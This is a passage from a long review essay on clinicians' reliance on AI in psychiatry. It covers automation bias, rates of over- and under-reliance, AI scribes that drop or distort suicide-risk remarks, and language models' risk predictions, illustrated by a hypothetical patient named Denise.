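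Nearly all of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. But models have improved since most of those studies, and some of the newer evidence involves real patients. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, notes in an article carried by KQ2 that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing emergency room patients in an April 2026 study. He adds that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, because someone must then decide on a plan that suits the patient. HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026) reports that AI was about as accurate as dermatologists in 11 studies of melanoma that followed more than 2,500 patients.

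Clinicians are also scarce. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors, who described long waits for psychiatric care and general practitioners with little training in it. One family doctor hoped that AI could "cut out doctors when they're not needed". Without automated help, some patients may get no help for months, so requiring a clinician to approve every step could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

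In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. They may be right, but they also have jobs and status to protect. Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting doctors' jobs does not help patients if involving doctors leads to more injuries.

The case for replacing the clinician is strongest for decisions that are routine, reversible and easy to check, and that the patient can refuse. Renewing a stable patient's antidepressant, as proposed in Utah's pilot, is a reasonable candidate. Detaining Denise is not on Emanuel's list of tasks and has none of these features. She can't refuse, the hospital can't undo the night she spends detained, and it may never learn whether the decision was right.

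The psychiatrist can stay in charge of that decision even if he doesn't predict better than the software. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In Denise's case, the software could combine her history and answers into a probability, while the psychiatrist could establish what happened this week, hear her objections and decide whether the law and the likely benefit justify holding her. If he adjusted the probability, the hospital could record why and later check whether such adjustments made the predictions better or worse.

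## How clinicians come to defer to a machine

Denise's psychiatrist can correct a misleading score only if he forms his own judgement and holds on to it. In experiments, clinicians often abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice from software. They also ignore correct advice. Most of these experiments used written cases, so they show that both mistakes happen but not how often they happen on a ward.

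### How automation bias works

The psychiatrist often sees the score before he sees the patient. If Denise's chart opens with a high-risk alert, he starts from "high risk" and adjusts as he learns more. People tend to adjust too little from a starting point, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The alert may also change what he asks. He might press Denise about her overdose and ask less about the sister who has offered to look after her.

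Checking the output takes time. To verify a summary of Denise's notes, the psychiatrist would have to read the notes, which the summary was meant to avoid. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes aviation research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that clinicians rely on software most when they are under time pressure or have a heavy workload. Many emergency departments work under these conditions at midnight.

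Disagreeing with the software can also feel risky. If the psychiatrist follows a high score and admits Denise unnecessarily, probably nobody will know. If he overrides it and she dies, the record will contain a warning he rejected, and he may fear a lawsuit. The software may also seem authoritative because its developers trained it on far more patients than he will ever meet. The article on explainability warns that clinicians may even reverse their own correct decisions.

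It is reasonable for clinicians to give a lot of weight to a tool that is right nine times out of ten. Their deference becomes a bias when they give the tool the same weight despite good evidence against it. People also defer to other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. But a faulty model can mislead every clinician in a hospital in the same direction, whereas one colleague's bad advice affects a few patients.

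### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

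The psychiatrist would make the first kind of error if he detained Denise because of a high score, even though everything he had learned that night suggested she was safe. *Black Box Warning* cites a cardiology example in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

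He would commit the second kind, an error of omission, if he never asked about the dog because no alert appeared. The best evidence on omission comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

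Omission is a particular concern with suicide risk, because the models in the cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves. Suppose a model flags 45% of the patients who will attempt suicide, and an unaided clinician would recognise 50% of them, independently of the model. If the hospital acts whenever either one identifies a patient, it should find 45% + (55% × 0.5), or 72.5%, of these patients. But if clinicians became less watchful when no alert appeared, by the same proportion as the breast-screening readers, they would recognise only about 27% of the patients the model missed, and the total would fall to about 60%. Even though no clinician had followed wrong advice, the hospital would lose more than half of the benefit of adding the model.

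### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), participants record a first judgement, see the advice and then give a final judgement. When only one of the first judgement and the advice is right, there are four possible outcomes.

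| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Under-reliance |

Each failure can then be expressed as a rate:

over-reliance rate = over-reliance ÷ (over-reliance + correct self-reliance)

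under-reliance rate = under-reliance ÷ (under-reliance + correct reliance on AI)

Suppose a psychiatrist and a software program each judge the same 100 written cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the software is right in another 20, and only the psychiatrist is right in the last 10. His first judgements are 70% accurate, and the software is 80% accurate.

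After seeing the advice, he switches in 8 of the 20 cases where he was wrong and in 4 of the 10 where he was right. His under-reliance rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and his over-reliance rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. His final accuracy is 70 + 8 − 4 = 74%, which is better than his own but worse than the software's, as happened to clinicians in several trials. To beat the software, he would have to get better at judging when its advice is right. If he switched in 16 of the 20 cases and only 2 of the 10, he would reach 84%.

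The calculation leaves out cases in which the clinician's first judgement matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the software or would have reached the same answer anyway. The override rate is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes. This psychiatrist rejected the software's advice in 18 of 30 disagreements, and 12 of those 18 rejections were mistakes.

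Researchers have mostly used written cases to study clinicians' reliance on AI. One reason is that clinicians in ordinary practice rarely record a first judgement before seeing the AI's output, and there may be no correct answer to check against.

### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 89% of them in psychiatry. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. Twelve of the descriptions included a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model.

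Five experts in psychiatric drugs had already rated 24 treatments for each patient as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0). The researchers invented the supposed model's recommendations, making eight the best choice and four a poor one. One poor recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

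| Condition | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| All recommendations together | 0.356 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| Wrong recommendation, with a list of patient features behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong recommendations significantly lowered the score, while correct ones made no significant difference. The score was lowest when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation highlighting four facts from the patient's history. Such a list looks like a reason for the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice is right. When wrong recommendations had no explanation, the score was 0.298, which was not significantly different from the lowest score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations don't protect clinicians than that they cause further harm.

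The clinicians' confidence was about the same whether they had correct advice, wrong advice or none. They rated the wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than the correct ones (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5).

These clinicians lost more points by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Accepting a correct recommendation earned a full point, yet they averaged 0.384 when the right answer was on the screen. Correct advice raised their average score by 0.027, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. At those rates, a tool has to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering the average, and the simulated tool was right 67% of the time. Even a tool that was right 90% of the time would have raised the average by less than 0.02.

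The scores measure agreement with five experts, not whether patients got better. Some participants may also not have read the cases carefully. The researchers recruited clinicians through social media over two days in August 2019 and paid them with a $20 gift card. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Knowledge may make people sceptical, but 5% is close to the roughly 4% expected from choosing at random among 24 drugs, and clinicians who reported more familiarity also made worse choices.

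### When the software recommends treatment

Family doctors and general internists prescribe many antidepressants but have less psychiatric training than psychiatrists. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 of these physicians in the United States a written case about a patient with symptoms of depression or of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD referral. They then read about an AI tool, received a randomly chosen recommendation from it and made a final decision.

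| First assessment | AI's recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment or referral | Treat or refer | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Against treatment or referral | Do not | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| For treatment or referral | Do not | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| For treatment or referral | Treat or refer | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, so not every change was due to the advice. Subtracting those changes gives a rough estimate of the advice's influence. Contrary advice raised the share who changed by about 48 percentage points among physicians initially against treatment, and by 17 points among those initially in favour. The 48-point estimate is imprecise. The odds of changing were nine times as high with contrary advice, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 28.9.

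Ryan and colleagues suggest that turning down a recommended treatment may feel riskier than giving one that the software advised against. If so, a prompt to admit Denise might influence her psychiatrist more than a reassuring score would. But prescribing an antidepressant or making a referral is fairly low-risk, and the researchers don't know whether physicians would defer as readily when more was at stake.

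Two-thirds of the physicians who first opposed treatment changed their minds when the AI recommended it, but only about a quarter said the AI had made the difference. The others may not have noticed its influence, or may not have wanted to admit it. Asking clinicians is therefore a poor way to find out whether software affected them.

The cases in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) had no correct answer, so the study measures the AI's influence on physicians, not over-reliance. Some of the physicians who changed their decisions may have improved them. The survey ran from May 2023 to January 2024, and the researchers sampled 10,000 physicians to find 420 who would take part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, and many physicians have used much better tools since then. Participants said they relied slightly more on their own examination when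 prescribing than when referring. A longer description of the tool made no difference to their confidence in it.

### Whether training and experience help

Training in AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

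About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those in the flawed-advice group scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases, so if the other cases were unaffected, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred.

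The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Qazi's group later tested a behavioural prompt as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Clinical experience gives some protection against deferring to a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

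| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The drop from one column to the next overstates the harm, since the radiologists might not have scored 80% without help. The AI was also wrong far more often than the tools hospitals use.

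*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, compared participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, an AI tool would improve accuracy overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time, well below the 68% needed in the antidepressant experiment. For students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, which raises the break-even point to about 42%.

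The nearest comparison in mental health is a study of autism diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to assess real children's records, with and without software that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong, though the reported percentages imply that the second result comes from only four decisions. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. Both groups were highly confident whether or not the software was right.

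### Why clinicians may not notice a bad tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a faulty AI tool after using it repeatedly. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

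The 105 physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. On average, each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the second group, which meant about five fewer recoveries. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

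The label affected the evidence that the physicians collected. Because they treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients, they saw many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients for comparison. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either. Physicians who viewed AI more favourably were no more likely to follow the labels, so sceptics may be just as vulnerable.

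The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, which made the label harder to ignore than it would be in a clinic. But they got 60 immediate and unambiguous results, which no psychiatrist gets. If Denise's psychiatrist admits everyone with a high score and most of them survive, he might conclude that admission saved them, even if the scores were wrong and the patients would have survived at home.

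### Distrust of advice labelled as AI

Clinicians can also judge software too harshly. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists and trainees notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. All participants read the same summaries and recommendations, but the researchers told half of them that AI had produced these and the other half that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them.

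Participants rated the summaries 3.07 out of 5 when they believed AI had written them and 3.48 when they believed a psychiatrist had. They rated correct treatment recommendations 3.13 and 3.61 under the same two labels. They gave wrong recommendations low ratings under either label, at 1.75 and 1.86. The researchers had expected participants to prefer the AI.

Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a psychiatrist who has treated the patient could know things that are not in the notes. The gap was smaller when participants rated a summary's accuracy, which required comparing it with the full note. The label seems to have mattered most when they relied on a general impression.

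However, Maslej and colleagues collected ratings rather than decisions, and clinicians may follow advice even when they have a low opinion of it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong recommendations as less helpful but still chose worse drugs after seeing them.

According to Medical Economics (2026), about 75% of studies of algorithmic advice find that people distrust it and override it even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

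Users may stop trusting a tool whose mistakes all go in the same direction, even when it is right. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI models. Half of the advice from each model was wrong, but one model leaned heavily towards dengue because its training data contained too many dengue cases. Participants rejected nearly all of the skewed model's advice that would have corrected them, with an under-reliance rate of 88%, compared with 45% for the balanced model. They also resisted more of its bad advice, with an over-reliance rate of 25%, compared with 42%. Suicide alerts that are usually false alarms could have the same effect on clinicians.

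### Base-rate neglect

People interpreting a warning tend to give too little weight to how common the outcome is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians make it when interpreting positive mammograms, sometimes giving the test's sensitivity as the probability that the patient has cancer.

A clinician could make a similar mistake about a suicide alert. In the earlier calculation for outpatients, a tool with 95% specificity had a positive predictive value of 1.2%. A clinician who took the 95% to mean that a flagged patient was 95% likely to attempt suicide would overestimate the risk about eightyfold. Automation bias makes the mistake more dangerous, because the clinician would be deferring to a warning much stronger than the one the model gave.

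Software can also change a person's sense of how common something is. Von Felten and colleagues told their participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, and at first participants chose it less often than a cold. Advice from the skewed model doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced model. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed model also chose dengue more often *before* seeing its advice. They seem to have come to believe that dengue was as common as the advice implied.

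Suicide-risk models can have a similar fault, because some developers raised the proportion of attempts in the training data and did not correct the scores afterwards. Psychiatrists who used a model with inflated scores every day might gradually start to overestimate the risk of an attempt, even in patients whose scores they had not read. But von Felten's participants were lay people using a tool that was wrong half the time, so this effect on psychiatrists is a guess.

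### Written cases and real patients

The antidepressant and family-doctor experiments, the study of AI labels and the autism study all took place online with written records. This could have made clinicians defer more than they would in practice, because they had no patient to question and their mistakes would harm nobody. It could also have made them defer less, because they had no other patients waiting and no fear of an inquest.

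*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients outside psychiatry, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's output wholesale. A computer classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two sets did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. However, the trial doesn't show whether physicians would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

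In real mental-health screening, the available records show clinicians disregarding the machine more than deferring to it. Vanderbilt's neurology clinicians did not act on most of their alerts, and clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs seldom added their own high-risk flag for veterans the department's model had listed. Neither finding proves that clinicians relied too little on the machine, because nobody established which responses were right.

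The type of output may explain part of the difference from the experiments. Dismissing an alert spares a busy clinician extra work, and so does accepting a recommended drug or a drafted note. A psychiatrist could therefore ignore Denise's risk alert and, ten minutes later, sign an AI-drafted note without checking it.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use software for years may become worse at working without it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI for detecting growths in the bowel. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

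The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the researchers had no comparison group. Six months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The endoscopists might have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Van Zyl argues that psychologists face the same danger, especially trainees who read a suggested diagnosis before they have learned to form their own. The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes from colonoscopy, students writing essays with AI and surveys of the general public. None of this evidence shows a measured decline in the skills of psychologists or psychiatrists.

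The emergency clinicians in Bentley's study had little skill at predicting suicide attempts, so they had little to lose there by relying on a model. Their interviewing skill was more valuable, because the study's models used the answers they had recorded. If Denise's psychiatrist stopped asking careful questions because a score was already on the screen, both his own judgement and any model that used his answers would get worse. His hospital could detect the change only if it had assessed his interviews before installing the software.

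## When a language model prepares the assessment the clinician reads

A clinician who distrusts a risk score can ignore it and judge the patient from the notes and the interview. This is harder when a language model wrote the notes, because they condense the evidence, and a clinician who reads only the notes can't see what is missing.

A draft is also harder than an alert to recognise as advice. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that an alert arrives as a separate message, while an AI scribe's conclusions appear in the same place and format as the clinician's own writing. One draft can contain a history, a mental status examination and an assessment, each based on different evidence. The history retells what the patient said, so a clinician can check it against the recording. The mental status examination describes how the patient looked, moved,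 spoke and thought, and a recording captures only some of that. The assessment is a judgement about what is wrong and what to do.

Doctors in other specialties often say their findings aloud ("lungs clear"), and scribe software can transcribe them. Psychiatrists rarely tell a patient that she seems slow or unkempt, so the software has to guess. Roth and Ayers imagine a severely depressed patient who moves very slowly but answers coherently. The draft wrongly records "normal psychomotor activity" and then proposes ordinary outpatient care. Because the plan fits the observation, both look more convincing.

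### How a remark disappears

Suppose the clinic following up with Denise uses an AI intake interview. She talks to the software by phone the evening before her appointment. When asked how she is sleeping, she hesitates, then mentions something nobody has asked about.

| Step | What is left of the remark |
|---|---|
| Interview | "Badly. I'm not going to do anything, but some nights I think it'd be easier not to wake up." |
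| Transcript | The same words, without the hesitation |
| Summary | "Reports poor sleep. Denies suicidal intent." |
| Suggested risk level | Low |
| Clinician's edit | A nurse corrects the name of a sleeping tablet |
| Signature | The nurse signs the note, including the low rating |

Each statement in the summary is defensible. Denise does sleep badly, and she did say that she wouldn't do anything. But the summary leaves out what clinicians call a passive death wish, a wish to be dead without a plan to bring it about. In someone who took an overdose two years ago, that wish should lead to more questions, even though it doesn't prove that an attempt is close. The nurse has no reason to ask them, because the summary doesn't mention the wish. The word "denies" also suggests that somebody asked Denise about suicide, which the software never did.

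### Questions the software doesn't ask

Denise might never have made the remark if the software had not asked about sleep. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested how thoroughly a language model can interview. The team, led from Google DeepMind, trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated psychiatric patients and rewarded it for good communication, accurate diagnosis and safe decisions. Psychiatrists then played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the trained model and the original. Other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model was which, and they scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios.

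The trained model still missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 simulated intakes, compared with 96.9% for the original. Missing a single topic on a long checklist counted as a failure, so these rates make the gaps look worse than they were. The researchers also wrote 256 harder scenarios in which patients hid a crisis, invented symptoms or pressed for unsafe treatment. The trained model failed to explore a warning sign of serious harm in 6.2% of these, compared with 10.9% for the original. It did not recommend urgent care for a patient who needed it in 12.9%, compared with 30.5% for the original. The trained model often made this error because the patient had presented the problem as a routine physical complaint.

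Schmidgall and colleagues explain that software checking a model's output can't catch a question the model left out. It can block a dangerous prescription because the prescription appears in the output.

The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so psychiatrists might have missed some of the same things. A larger model might do better, but *MentalHospital* (2026), a test using simulated psychiatric patients, found a similar weakness in GPT-5.5. In interviews, that model scored 85 out of 100 for covering the patient's main complaint but only 56 for covering mental status.

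### What transcripts and summaries get wrong

The most detailed comparison of AI and human psychiatric notes comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. For *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) recorded six simulated admission interviews. Software transcribed each interview, and GPT-4 summarised it. The researchers then checked the AI's reports and the interviewers' own reports against the audio, item by item.

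About 9% of the words in the transcripts were wrong. Many such errors are harmless, but one changed "months" to "years". The report therefore dated the end of a relationship to five or six years earlier, which hid its connection with the patient's current depression.

On average, an AI report omitted 33.5 items from the interview, while a human report omitted 6.3. AI reports also contained more unsupported items (13.2 against 7.0), but that difference was not statistically significant. The software summarised the conversation in five-minute pieces and then joined the summaries, which may have separated some answers from their context.

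The AI reports both overstated and understated suicide risk. One stated "Suicidality is present" for a patient who had passive death wishes but no suicidal thoughts or plans. Another put "brief thoughts about non-existence" under psychiatric history, after a long list of symptoms the patient did not have, where a clinician looking for current risk could easily miss it. The human reports had errors too. One interviewer wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, but the AI report correctly recorded that she hadn't.

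Six interviews with an old model can't show how often today's products make such mistakes, and some of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the software. But there is other evidence that scribes lose psychiatric information. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's approval of 20 AI scribes. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that in simulated visits, 17 of the 20 missed important details about patients' mental health and 12 recorded the wrong drug. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that 45% of the scribes invented content. These figures count the products that made a mistake, not how often each one did. The testing took place before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024, so they may have improved since.

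The best source here on error rates in real care comes from general medicine. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to assess 356 drafts from their own clinics in 2024. Of these drafts, 18% omitted something, 11.5% included something invented, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians worked from memory, usually on the same day, and did not check the recordings. They could not report omissions of details they had also forgotten, so the true omission rate may be higher.

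Whether software omits information may depend on its task. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examined a language model that rewrote psychiatrists' finished notes in everyday language. The model misinterpreted some statements and attributed others to the wrong person, but the researchers found no omissions. The psychiatrists had already chosen what to include in those notes, whereas software that writes a note from an interview has to leave much of the interview out.

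Omission rates also vary by subject. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that 13.2% of answers to 2,075 mental-health questions left out something they should have included. For questions about crisis and suicide, the share was 36.2%. The study tested answers to questions, not clinical notes, but its results are a reason to measure a scribe's omissions about suicide separately, because a good average could hide a poor result on the subject where an omission does most harm.

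### How well language models judge risk

Some tools also suggest a risk level or diagnosis. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on patients of Brightside Health, an American provider of online mental-health care. All four researchers worked for Brightside and held its stock.

At intake, patients described in their own words what they were feeling. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-4 and to six senior clinicians, and asked both to predict which patients would report suicidal thoughts with a specific plan. The researchers compared 140 patients who reported a plan at intake with 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 and the clinicians then made a second prediction after learning whether each patient had attempted suicide before. The last column in the table is the positive likelihood ratio, calculated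 from the other two columns.

| Basis for the prediction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, patient's answer | 62% | 71% | 2.1 |
| Clinicians' average, patient's answer | 53% | 82% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, answer and past attempts | 84% | 51% | 1.7 |
| Clinicians' average, answer and past attempts | 59% | 86% | 4.2 |
| Past attempt alone | 39% | 93% | 5.6 |

GPT-4 flagged more of the patients with a suicide plan than the clinicians did, but it also raised more false alarms. Adding past suicide attempts to its input made its flags less informative, because it then flagged about half of the patients who had no suicidal thoughts. A rule that flagged everyone with a past attempt had the highest likelihood ratio, but it missed most of the patients with a plan.

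The study also shows the limits of inferring risk from answers that don't state it directly. GPT-4 found no sign of risk in the answers of 42 of the 140 patients who had a plan, and the clinicians on average recognised only 22% of those 42. Brightside knew about the plans because its intake questionnaire asked about them.

In other tests, older models were too ready to see illness or danger. In July 2024, Lauderdale and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini four invented veterans' cases and the table that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to rate suicide risk. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) compares the models' ratings with those of 42 clinicians. On a nine-point scale of immediate risk, clinicians rated the least urgent case 5.8 and the models rated it 7.6. Clinicians rated the most urgent case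 8.7 and the models rated it 8.2. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four veterans every time, so its advice would not have helped a clinician decide who needed a bed most. There were no outcomes to check, so the study measures only agreement with clinicians, who may also have been wrong.

Diagnosis shows a similar pattern. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Karthik Sarma and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, which used 93 cases from a psychiatric textbook. GPT-4o identified about 77% of the correct diagnoses, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. The researchers then made the models answer yes-or-no questions from an expert's decision tree. With this method, about 65% of the diagnoses given were correct, but the share of correct diagnoses identified fell to 71%. The study appeared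 in 2026, but its newest model dates from 2024. Sarma expected much worse results with real patients, because a written case is easier to diagnose.

These models tended to overestimate danger when a written case set out the symptoms plainly. The newer model that Schmidgall and colleagues trained sometimes underestimated danger when a patient concealed it and the model had to draw it out. A clinic therefore can't assume that software that overestimates danger in textbook cases will always be overcautious. A false diagnosis that the clinician signs may also raise the patient's future risk scores.

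### What clinicians change before they sign

Clinicians are supposed to correct the draft. In the project at Davis, the median change was 9% of the words, and physicians left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. The amount of editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

If serious errors were as common in the untouched drafts as in the rest, these figures imply that about 8 in every 1,000 notes (14.9% × 5.3%) would enter the record with a serious error that nobody had tried to fix. This rough estimate may be too high, because physicians may have left the good drafts alone, or too low, because they may also have missed errors in the drafts they edited.

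Some errors are hard to see because the wording is ordinary. Roth and Ayers compare "patient denies suicidal ideation", which implies that the clinician asked and the patient said no, with "patient does not endorse suicidal ideation", which leaves open whether anyone asked. A psychiatrist may choose carefully between these phrases. If the software swaps them, the sentence still reads normally, and the psychiatrist has to remember a choice that nobody said aloud to notice the error.

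*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked a patient about hearing voices. The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation into psychiatric language, but the researchers saw a danger in it because the scribe could use the same wording when nobody had asked about voices.

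Reviewing a draft may also involve less thought than writing a note. Roth and Ayers argue that psychiatrists often work out what they think about a patient while writing, and may notice contradictions they had not resolved in the interview. If the software writes first, the psychiatrist starts from its account. The argument is plausible and fits the trials in which wrong chatbot advice misled physicians, but Roth and Ayers acknowledge that nobody has tested it with AI-drafted psychiatric notes.

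### The case for AI drafts

Without an AI draft, a tired clinician often types the assessment from memory. Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, argues that AI should take over the repetitive parts of an assessment. At home, patients would answer an avatar's questions about past admissions, drugs and symptoms, then correct the resulting summary before the clinician saw it. The software could point out inconsistent answers, which might mean the patient was too unwell to give a reliable account. Clinicians would have more time for the main problem.

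*AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* discloses that Correll is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, which is developing software of this kind. But parts of the argument have independent support. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from outpatient care outside psychiatry. The AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Roth and Ayers cite a randomised trial of commercial scribes that found modest time savings and some improvement in burnout. A geriatrician told JMIR that his scribe let him make eye contact with patients and got him home half an hour earlier. Psychiatric patients disclose more to someone who seems to be listening, so that eye contact may improve the assessment itself.

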